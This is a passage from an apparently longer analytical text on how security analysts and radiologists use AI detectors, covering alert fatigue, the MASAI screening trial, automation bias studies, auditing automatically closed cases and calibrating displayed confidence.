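Surveys of security staff describe that education, but most come from companies with something to sell. Techzine reports a survey of 1,450 security professionals by Vectra AI, which sells an AI product meant to relieve alert fatigue. Respondents received an average of 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 in 2024 (the figure that Rastogi and colleagues cite), and left 63% of them unhandled. Despite the drop in volume, teams still spent an average of two and a half hours a day on triage. 59% of respondents felt that vendors overwhelm them with meaningless alerts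 to avoid responsibility for a breach. Vendors do have that incentive, since they get the blame for a missed threat while the customer has to check the alerts. But 69% worried every week that a real threat was hidden among the alerts, so they still believed that some were real.

Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper for the training organisation SANS, gives a similar volume of more than 3,000 alerts a day. He writes that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated, and cites SANS's 2025 survey, in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace.

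None of these figures shows whether the neglect is excessive. Analysts might leave alerts unopened because they lack time, because they have correctly judged the alerts worthless, or because they have stopped paying attention to alerts in general. A SOC can use its own records to distinguish the last two explanations by comparing, for each detection rule, the share of alerts that were real with the share that analysts opened. Someone has to investigate a random sample to estimate the first share, because the alerts that analysts chose to open may not be representative. If analysts open alerts from a rule with a 16% predictive value far more often than those from a rule with a 2% value, they are discriminating sensibly. If they neglect both equally, the worse rule has probably led them to ignore the better one, and switching it off may help more than urging analysts to be vigilant.

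### Three ways to divide the cases

A detector can pass everything suspicious to an analyst, as in the examples above. It can also sort cases by risk, so that the riskiest come first or get more scrutiny, or close some without anyone looking at them. The same detector, with the same scores, can be used in all three ways.

The 590 alerts at the 1% base rate have an average predictive value of 16%. A second, higher cut-off, set at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, splits them into a strong band of 126 and a weak band of 464.

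| Arrangement | Alerts checked | Share real | Threats nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything suspicious | 590 in order of arrival | 16% | 5 |
| Sort by risk | 126, then 464 | 61%, then 4% | 5 |
| Close the weak band unseen | 126 | 61% | 24 |

Sorting alerts by score helps most when the team can't finish the queue. With time for only 126 checks, analysts using the same detector would find about 20 threats if they took alerts in order of arrival and 76 if they started with the highest scores. Sorting needs only the detector's score for each case, which is lost if the detector reports just whether to alert.

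The weak band also shows why the checking rule should be applied to individual alerts and not to the average. If averting a threat is worth 20 checks, the queue as a whole is well worth opening, but the 464 weak alerts are better closed unseen, because opening them takes 464 checks and averts losses worth only 375. If a threat were worth 25 checks, opening them would be the better choice. With margins this thin, closure is hard to justify just by the checks it saves. A SOC that closes the bottom of its list also won't notice real threats turning up there unless it goes looking, as it could if it only sorted the alerts.

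Closing cases automatically is riskier in a SOC than in a clinic, because an attacker who learns which alerts the system closes can make an attack resemble them.

### What sorting does to the analyst's criterion

As a side effect, sorting gives the analyst different base rates in different parts of the day. The best figures come from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), a large randomised trial in Sweden in which a commercial detector, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported how many cancers radiologists found at each risk level among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

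| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |
| Riskiest 1% (part of 10) | 490 | 136 | 277.6 |

A radiologist reading low-scoring examinations will read about 5,000 for each cancer found. Among examinations that score 10, one in 14 is a cancer. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, the radiologist should therefore recall women with a score of 10 on much weaker evidence than women with low scores. However, Meyer and Kuchar cite many studies, on tasks from quality control to reading dental images, in which people moved their criterion in the right direction but too little.

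Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested radiologists with an extreme base rate. Of 758 screening mammograms taken at the Karolinska University Hospital in 2010–2013, half came from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and half from women who stayed healthy. Three breast radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read the images without knowing this proportion. Two readers judged each examination, and a consensus discussion followed if either flagged it. Six weeks later they repeated the readings with a commercial detector, Lunit's Insight MMG, whose marks and scores they could see while reading. Its threshold came from an earlier study, which set it to produce about as many false alarms as an average radiologist does in ordinary screening.

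The original radiologists had read the same images at the normal base rate, and their decisions came from the hospital's records. The last two columns below are calculated from the published hit and false-alarm rates.

| Who decided | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Study radiologists alone | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.22 |
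| Study radiologists with the detector | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Detector alone | 69% | 4% | 2.2 | 0.63 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and unintentionally began to flag on weaker evidence. Their criterion did drop a long way, with ln β falling by about 2.5. By a rough calculation, it should have fallen by about 5, because about 7 in 1,000 women in ordinary screening have a cancer that surfaces within two years, compared with half the women on the study list. The smaller drop fits the older finding that people adjust too little. However, the consequences of a decision differ between the two settings, since no woman faces a biopsy because of a decision in a reader study.

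But the criterion can't be the full explanation, because d′ fell too, meaning that the study radiologists were worse than the original radiologists at telling the two groups apart. They were different people, and they lacked the earlier images, biopsy history and reports of symptoms that the original radiologists could use. That missing information probably accounts for some of the 33% false-alarm rate.

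The detector shifted the radiologists' decisions towards its own settings. With it they recalled 71 fewer healthy women and found 23 fewer cancers, missing 39 that they had caught before and catching 16 that they had missed. Nearly all the changed decisions went from "flag" to "no flag". This happened on 66 of 321 examinations in one of the two reading positions and on 102 of 251 in the other, while only six decisions in total changed the other way. About a third of the changes to "no flag" were wrong. The radiologists withdrew flags most often on faint signs, such as an asymmetry in the tissue, and seldom when they had rated a finding as clearly suspicious. They were also faster, taking a mean of 13 seconds for the two readings instead of 21.

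Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this pull, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other, from a general rise in errors caused by blindly accepting bad advice. Their radiologists seem to show mostly the pull, and their d′ rose when they had the detector. On a list where half the women have cancer, missing 23 more cancers to spare 71 healthy women a recall does more harm than good. In ordinary screening, where healthy women outnumber those with cancer by more than 100 to one, the same change in rates would spare more than 300 recalls for each additional cancer missed, and might do more good than harm. However, the session with the detector always came second, so practice and memory may account for part of the change. Three readers are also too few to show how radiologists in general respond.

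### The MASAI trial

Lång and colleagues designed MASAI to use this effect. They expected radiologists who knew an examination's risk score to raise fewer false alarms among low-scoring examinations and miss fewer cancers among high-scoring ones. In the terms of the previous section, they wanted radiologists to use a contingent criterion.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, which is the European standard. In the other group, one radiologist read the examinations that the detector scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. These radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images without marks around suspicious regions, then turned the marks on. They had instructions to recall any woman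 whose examination was in the riskiest 1%, unless the detector was obviously wrong. Sixteen breast radiologists took part, 14 of them with more than five years' experience.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of screening itself. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years after a woman's last screening.

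| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Predictive value of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. They could have lowered their criterion for risky examinations and raised it for the others, or the AI's marks could have drawn their attention to small tumours. Lowering the criterion for every examination can't explain the result, because it would have raised false alarms as well as detections.

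The trial doesn't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the different number of readers, because the AI group had all three at once. Nobody ran the detector on the control group's images, so there is no way to compare how the two groups treated examinations of equal risk. The trial also has no result for the detector alone, so it shows augmentation over standard reading but doesn't test synergy. The radiologists were not simply obeying, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest 1% despite their instructions. In the interim data, 72% of the women they recalled from that 1% had cancer, compared with 28% of all women recalled in the AI group.

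The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because they show what screening failed to catch. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, and the ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported reading if it produced at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, and the result falls within that margin. Lund University promises fewer missed cancers in the headline of *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The count was lower with AI, but the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction.

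The higher hit rate, which was statistically significant, also needs careful interpretation. The hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It rose mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. The AI group had 420 cancers of both kinds combined and the control group had 355, although random assignment had made the two groups alike. Some of the extra 65 are presumably tumours that would have surfaced at the next screening or later, and finding these early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer. These findings are encouraging, but the next rounds of screening will provide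 better evidence.

The detection advantage was 20% at the interim analysis and had grown by the final one. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the detector and learned to trust it as they saw the outcomes for women they had recalled. Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones gives about 7.2 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 4.6 without among those who joined last. Part of the increase therefore came from a lower detection rate in the control group, which learning about the AI can't explain, and the numbers are small enough that chance could account for much of the increase.

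I would put more weight on the saving in readings than on the 29% gain in detection when planning a similar arrangement. The saving follows almost directly from reading 93% of examinations once instead of twice, and the interval cancers suggest that this did no great harm. The gain in detection could depend on the radiologists, who were mostly experienced, worked at one centre and recalled few women to begin with. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a programme of nearly 700,000 women that should show how well AI support works elsewhere.

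### Auditing the cases nobody sees

In MASAI a radiologist read every examination, even those with a score of 1. The obvious next way to save time is to close low-scoring examinations without a radiologist reading them. On a rough estimate from the interim figures, this would remove about 30,000 of the 46,000 readings and miss six of the 244 cancers. By the checking rule, reading those examinations is worthwhile if finding one cancer is worth more than 5,000 readings, or 100 hours of one radiologist's time at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

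But six is probably an underestimate. The radiologists who found those cancers knew that the score was low, and may have demanded more evidence because of it. The count also leaves out cancers that both the detector and the radiologist missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective analysis of Norwegian screening, shows how large that group can be. The newest version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. Judging a detector only by the cancers that radiologists already catch therefore makes it look much safer than it is.

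An audit therefore needs a way to check for missed threats that doesn't rely on the detector. The simplest is to investigate a random sample of the closed cases fully, but the sample has to be large. In the 1% example, the detector raises no alert on 9,410 events, of which five are threats. A random check of 500 would miss all five about three times in four, so finding no threats in it proves very little. As a rule of thumb, if n randomly chosen cases contain no threat, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 cases is a threat therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no threat among them.

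Analysts learn more from the same number of investigations if they sample more heavily where threats are more likely. A SOC might investigate one in five of the alerts that it closed automatically and one in 100 of the events that raised no alert. To estimate the total number of threats, it would then count each threat found in the first group as five and each in the second as 100. The SOC should still randomly sample everything else, because only that sample can catch a kind of attack the detector doesn't recognise.

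The reviewer should not know that a case comes from the closed pile. The Karolinska radiologists shifted their criterion when the mix of cases changed, and a reviewer who opens a folder of "probably harmless" cases will probably do the same, in the direction that makes the detector look good. Mixing the sampled cases into the ordinary queue avoids this and takes less work than a separate exercise.

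Even a careful second review will miss some cases. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, so a reviewer who re-reads the images would miss most of them. The rest have to be found through later outcomes. A screening programme can match its closed examinations against the cancer registry. When a SOC learns of an incident by another route, such as a customer's complaint or a ransom note, it can trace the incident back to the alerts it closed. It can also stage harmless attacks of known kinds and count how many the detector closes. This gives a hit rate within days, but only for attacks that someone thought to stage.

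The plan should set the limits that trigger action before closure begins. The MASAI team could halt the trial if fewer than three cancers were found per 1,000 women, and they watched for any fall in the recall rate below the clinic's usual 2.1%. The recall rate was easier to track because it didn't require biopsy results. The audit restarts with each new version of the detector, because even an improvement can change which cases fall below the cutoff. Between two versions of Transpara, the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%.

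## How analysts come to trust or distrust a detector

Analysts usually have an opinion of a detector before they use it. That opinion can change a great deal over the first few dozen cases, then tends to settle. Reliance changes separately from trust, because workload, working rules and fear of blame affect what analysts do whether or not they trust the detector.

### Reputation before first use

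Before the first case, an analyst has little to judge a detector by except the vendor's claims, colleagues' stories and memories of earlier products. A senior radiologist who advised on *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, an experiment with priming and explanations in mammography, thought that many radiologists had bad experiences with older detection software and might distrust a newer system as a result. The researchers took this informed guess seriously enough to allow for participants' past use of such tools.

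Reputation can also lead people to trust a detector more than they have reason to. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested a commercial detector for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Many of the participating radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had tuned it to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook.

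People's opinion of a source may matter less once they see its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. The face-matching volunteers mentioned earlier also gave the source they said they trusted less as much weight as the other. An analyst who initially says they are sceptical of the detector may therefore still follow its first verdicts.

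### A run of right answers

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on overreliance in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The system was simulated, and for each mammogram it suggested a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide a patient's next step. The suggestion was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

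| Experience | Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The times in the third column come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. "Moderately experienced" meant about a year of reading mammograms, so only the five radiologists in the last row resemble the staff of an established screening programme. Those five still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

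The direction of the errors is further evidence that the suggestions helped cause them. When the system suggested a more suspicious category than the true one, inexperienced radiologists leaned towards it most, with a mean bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

If the percentages in the table hold for the 40 later mammograms, the three groups rated about 62%, 64% and 71% of them correctly. The suggestions were correct on 70%, so the two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every suggestion. Instead, they gave the wrong category on about a fifth of the mammograms where the suggestion was right.

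The inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten. Deferring is understandable for someone with so little confidence, and the system's opening run of ten correct cases encouraged it. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten cases in a row right only about 3% of the time, so the radiologists had some reason to overestimate this one. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that reading times fell over the session for both inexperienced and experienced readers. Growing trust could explain this, but so could growing familiarity with the screen.

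The experiment has serious limits. Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The radiologists also didn't read the same mammograms without suggestions. The drop from 80% to 20% therefore doesn't measure the harm the suggestions did, since the 12 mammograms may have been harder to rate anyway.

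The high error rate could even have made the radiologists more careful than they would be at work. Someone who sees a dozen wrong suggestions in an afternoon has many chances to become suspicious, while a radiologist using a good detector may go weeks without seeing an obvious mistake. Errors at work would then be much rarer, but the radiologist could be more likely to miss each one.

### The same question with a real detector

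Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study fills some of these gaps, because it used mdbrain, a product already in clinical use, and compared aided with unaided reading. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, read 20 MRI scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the detector's marks and once without. The detector had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a blood vessel, in ten of the scans and only real aneurysms in the other ten.

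Here too the researchers built up trust beforehand, by showing the radiologists five scans on which the detector was right. They also told them to look at the marks before the original images, which probably strengthened the marks' influence. Each cell in the table gives the result without the detector and then with it.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
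| False marks rated "certainly not an aneurysm", out of 30 | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| Follow-up MRI scans recommended for false marks | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Mean reading time, seconds | 228 → 164 | 157 → 126 | 154 → 118 |
| Hit rate, per aneurysm | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| False-alarm rate, per patient | 19% → 34% | 30% → 21% | 12% → 6% |

The detector's false marks made the nine radiologists more suspicious overall, but most of the change came from the three trainees, who were also the only group to recommend significantly more follow-up. Most of the suspicion ratings that rose were for arteries that the same reader had confidently called clear without the detector.

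The trainees also gained a lot from the detector. They missed nearly a third of the aneurysms without it and none with it. Deferring to the detector gave them its correct detections but also some of its false alarms. Their false-alarm rate rose, although the increase was not statistically significant with so few scans.

Reading time fell by about a fifth or more in every group, including the very experienced radiologists, whose ratings of false marks hardly changed. They evidently let the detector save them time even though they didn't accept its false marks. If they saved that time by looking less closely at unmarked arteries, they were relying on the detector not to have missed anything. Some of the readers suspected as much, and warned that having the detector's results encourages complacency. Two radiologists also said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark they didn't believe, for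 fear of legal consequences.

Kim and colleagues' experiment can't show how much accuracy readers lose by trusting a detector when it misses an aneurysm, because they used only aneurysm scans that the detector had marked correctly. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham included the detector's misses in a pilot study, which AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported in July 2026. Ten mammography readers judged 60 cases unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial detector. On the 14 cancers that the detector missed, the median hit rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the detector.

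On 14 harmless cases that the detector wrongly marked, the readers' false-alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%, the opposite of the effect Kim and colleagues saw among trainees. On one normal mammogram with three false marks, six of the ten readers wanted a recall when unaided, but only two did with the detector. The detector scored the marks at 35%, 35% and 10%, and readers may have found such low scores reassuring.

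These results are consistent with readers treating the absence of an alert as a sign that there was no cancer. The eye-tracking data give this some support, since readers fixated on the missed cancers slightly less often with the detector (0.44 times a second) than without it (0.47). But the readers could also have become less ready to recall anyone, which would lower both rates, and the Karolinska radiologists shifted in that direction with their detector. Under either explanation, the Nottingham results are a reason to worry about missing alerts as well as false ones, because analysts can examine and reject a false alert but have nothing to check when no alert appears.

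### The first visible error

Analysts can also reject a detector too readily. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion and treats it as the counterpart of automation bias. Part of the idea is that people forgive a machine's mistakes less easily than a person's, though studies disagree about how widely this holds.

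A simple rule can show how much one error should matter. The analyst starts with a tally of one right answer and one wrong one, to represent ignorance, then adds each new case and uses the share of right answers to estimate the detector's accuracy. After ten right answers, the estimate is 11/12, or 92%. An error on the eleventh case lowers it to 11/13, or 85%. If the error comes on the first case instead, the estimate drops to 1/3, and the analyst has good reason to be wary. Ten right answers after that raise it to the same 85%. As long as the detector hasn't changed, the order of its successes and failures should make no difference to the final estimate.

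*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) describes people who did not behave this way. The participants, not all of them professional analysts, triaged alerts in a simulated SOC with recommendations from an AI tool. Some alerts were clearly harmless, some clearly malicious, and some borderline or misleading. The researchers recorded what participants decided, how long they took and when they departed from the tool's advice, and periodically asked them to explain their reasoning.

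Participants responded to the tool in two main ways. Some accepted more and more of its recommendations, spent less time on each and called their decisions "obvious". Others saw misleading recommendations early and stayed sceptical. They kept checking by hand and often overrode the tool, even after it began making correct recommendations. A few switched between the two approaches depending on how serious or unclear an alert seemed. Once formed, a pattern tended to last, and a serious failure was more likely to disrupt it than a gradual improvement was.

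Participants also accepted assertively worded recommendations more often than hedged ones, even if they had been sceptical before. Frequent high-confidence recommendations led people to stop checking sooner. Sceptics treated cautious wording as proof that they had been right to doubt the tool.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The paper reports neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests. It also can't show that early errors cause lasting distrust, because all the participants saw the same alerts in the same order. The sceptics may have been the people who noticed the errors, or they may have been warier from the start. A test of the effect would need to give two randomly assigned groups the same set of recommendations, with the errors early for one group and late for the other.

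Analysts are most likely to notice a detector's errors on easy cases. If a detector flags the nightly backup as data theft, everyone on the shift recognises the backup and sees the mistake. If the same detector misjudges an obscure piece of malware, the analyst may not know the right answer either and may never discover the error. Without outcome feedback, the mistakes an analyst knows about will therefore be mostly on cases the analyst found easy, which will make the detector look incompetent.

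The cases that are hard for a detector aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for people. An analyst could still reasonably expect a detector that fails on an easy case to do even worse on a hard one, because that inference works fairly well for human colleagues. A detector that flags a routine backup probably has no information about the backup schedule. That is a good reason to doubt its other alerts about large file transfers, but not its verdicts on email attachments. The error that damages trust most may also do the least other harm, since an analyst who spots it at once loses only a few seconds.

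### Settled habit

People who have worked with AI tools for some time trust them more for some tasks than for others. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* reports on SANS's 2026 AI survey of 536 IT and security professionals. Respondents were comfortable with AI classifying threats or ranking vulnerabilities, but much less comfortable with it confirming that a threat was real or judging unusual behaviour. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, considered this sensible because the tools are good at structured problems and weak at new ones that depend on context. He advised "verifying in proportion to what being wrong costs you".

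In one year, the share of practitioners actively using AI in their security strategy rose from about half to 78%. The share reporting significant shortcomings in how it detects or responds to threats also rose, to 63%. Employers generally choose the tools, so an analyst can come to rely on one without being persuaded of its merits.

Two-thirds of respondents said that AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than 20 times. These figures can't show whether practitioners trust the tools too much. Twenty bad recommendations would be an excellent record if a tool had made 50,000 in total, but not if it had made only 100. Respondents could also count only the ones they noticed.

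The survey measures stated trust, which may vary more by task than people's behavior does. Its respondents described different levels of trust for different tasks, whereas Malamas and Koutras's participants mostly settled into one way of dealing with the tool. The people and tools were different, so the two findings don't contradict each other. A SOC can compare stated trust with behavior among its own staff by asking analysts how far they trust the detector on each type of alert, then checking how often they overrule it on each type and how often they were right to do so.

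Habits formed with a detector might persist when it is not in use. Sánchez reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, which had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without the AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Trust in the AI couldn't have directly affected these examinations, but the doctors may have got used to waiting for a prompt or lost some skill. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients could also account for the difference.

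### Radiologists who underused good advice

The largest of these radiology experiments found the opposite fault to the one Dratsch and colleagues reported. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with AI predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The AI was a real image classifier that gave a probability for each disease. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

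The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' average performance, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the radiologists moved their own probabilities towards them. The predictions improved performance when the AI was highly confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of a case, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident.

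Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first, which they call automation neglect, is giving the AI too little weight relative to one's own information. On its own, this would reduce the benefit radiologists get from the AI but not eliminate it. The second is treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it comes largely from the same X-ray the radiologist is reading, and this mistake can make assistance harmful.

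Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and the X-ray persuades a radiologist that the odds are 3 to 1 in favour. The AI also reports 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If the two had independent evidence, the odds would multiply to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both are relying on exactly the same shadow, the AI adds nothing and the probability should stay at 75%. In that case, a radiologist who treats the AI as independent but gives it only half its weight multiplies 3 by √3 and ends up at 84%, which is still too high despite the discount.

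Telling analysts to trust a good detector more could make their decisions worse unless they also understand which evidence they and the detector share. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists currently use AI, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. If radiologists could correctly combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment, far more cases would go to radiologists with AI assistance.

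A radiologist could also underuse a detector in general and still make particular errors by following it. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when the advice was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight radiologists gave to advice of all kinds. Their participants also differed, since most of the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had read mammograms for about a year or less.

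Individuals vary a good deal in how much they gain from AI assistance. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists, probably from the same experiment as Agarwal and colleagues, so the two papers' results are not independent. With the AI's help, one radiologist's average error grew by 1.3 points on a 100-point scale and another's shrank by 1.4. The radiologists' unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. The accuracy of the AI's prediction was a much better predictor of benefit.

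This can be reconciled with the aneurysm study, in which experience mattered a great deal. The trainees in that study deferred more, which increased both their hits and their false alarms. If the benefit of the extra hits roughly cancels the harm of the extra false alarms, experience can predict how much people defer without predicting how much their overall performance improves.

Yu and colleagues found no reliable sign that AI helps weaker radiologists more. This matters to managers deciding who should have a detector, who might expect the weakest analysts to benefit most. When Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker radiologists did appear to benefit more. But that comparison is misleading, because a radiologist who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will probably do better on them next time, with or without AI. When the researchers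 used separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

### Introducing a detector

Researchers used the ten correct mammograms and the five correct aneurysm scans to build trust for an experiment. A sales demonstration that shows only successes builds trust in the same way, so a team that wants calibrated trust needs to introduce the detector differently.

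A good first step is a parallel run, in which analysts work as usual while the detector scores the same cases out of their sight and nobody acts on its scores. This gives the team a baseline for unaided performance and a chance to find the detector's more glaring mistakes before they reach a live queue. Bromiley recommends running a system in parallel for long enough to see where it drifts.

Analysts should see the detector's results broken down by type of case. Suppose a SOC checks 200 of the detector's verdicts and finds that 152 of 160 on suspicious emails are right, as are 24 of 40 on unusual logins. The detector's overall accuracy is 88%, but it is 95% on emails and only 60% on logins. With only 40 logins, that 60% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so the run should last long enough to include enough cases of the rarest important type.

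Analysts need separate figures for false alerts and missed threats. The radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study had many chances to see false marks, but they guessed the miss rate, and did so optimistically. If the parallel run is too short to estimate the miss rate for some kind of threat, it is better to tell analysts that the rate is unknown.

Analysts should also see typical failures before live use. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends training on common AI failures, an unaided first reading, a written record of the reader's initial impression, and teaching based on cases where the reader and the AI disagreed. Early failures may put analysts off, as Malamas and Koutras believe happened in their simulation. Showing each failure with its frequency should reduce that risk. An analyst who reads "It mistakes backups for data theft, in about one alert in 30" knows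 where to be careful, but without the number can't tell whether the mistake is rare or common.

This advice is based more on reasoning than on trials. Neither Dratsch and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compared different introductions. Yu and colleagues first trained their participants and showed them example predictions from the AI, but many still did no better with its help. Examples alone evidently don't teach people how much weight to give a detector.

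After the hidden run, a team can show analysts the detector's verdict once they have recorded their own, and review the disagreements together. The team should choose cases at random from the disagreements whose true answer has since been established, because the cases analysts remember will mostly involve backups.

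## Showing how sure the detector is

Knowing that a detector is right on 95% of suspicious emails doesn't tell an analyst which of today's alerts to doubt. Most detectors calculate a score for each case, though, and whoever designs the display decides how much of that score the analyst sees. A failed login could appear in any of these ways:

| Display | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Bare alert | Suspicious login |
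| Graded alert | Suspicious login, medium |
| Percentage | Intruder, 30% |
| Prediction set | Misconfigured script or intruder |
| Marked location | The log line, highlighted |

A bare alert doesn't show whether the score barely passed the criterion or was far above it. Graded levels show part of that information, and an accurate percentage shows all of it. A prediction set lists every answer that the detector can't rule out. A marked location shows the analyst where to look, but often not how likely a threat is. Written verdicts also convey confidence through fluent prose, whatever number accompanies them.

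### Checking a percentage

A detector's displayed confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right at that value. If a detector marks 200 alerts as 90% likely to be real, about 180 of them should be. Many scores look like probabilities but aren't calibrated. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) point out that the raw outputs of modern neural networks are at best a rough guide to uncertainty. Li and Steyvers (2026) say in *Learning to Trust* that current systems are particularly prone to overconfidence.

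To check calibration, a team takes a random sample of scored cases, establishes the truth about each, and groups them by score. Suppose 1,000 cases come out like this:

| Displayed score | Average score | Cases | Threats | Share that were threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 3% | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| 10–50% | 30% | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Above 50% | 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It is the gap between the average score and the true share in each group, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size:

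0.90 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.018

Alerts with an average confidence of 90% are real only 60% of the time, but the overall error still looks excellent, at 1.8 percentage points, because the 900 easy cases far outweigh the 40 that matter most. Where threats are rare, a buyer should therefore ask for the whole table. The top group also needs more than 40 cases to show precisely what share of its alerts are real.

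Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. One that displayed 6.3% for all 1,000 cases would be perfectly calibrated, because 63 of them are threats, but it couldn't tell threats from harmless cases.

### The same score at another base rate

A percentage that was correct where the vendor tested the detector can be badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose a detector's "90%" was calibrated on a stream in which 10% of cases were threats. The odds that a case was a threat started at 1 to 9, and a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence in the case multiplied the odds by 81. If threats and harmless cases each look the same in a new stream as they did in the old one, that factor still applies, and only the starting odds change.

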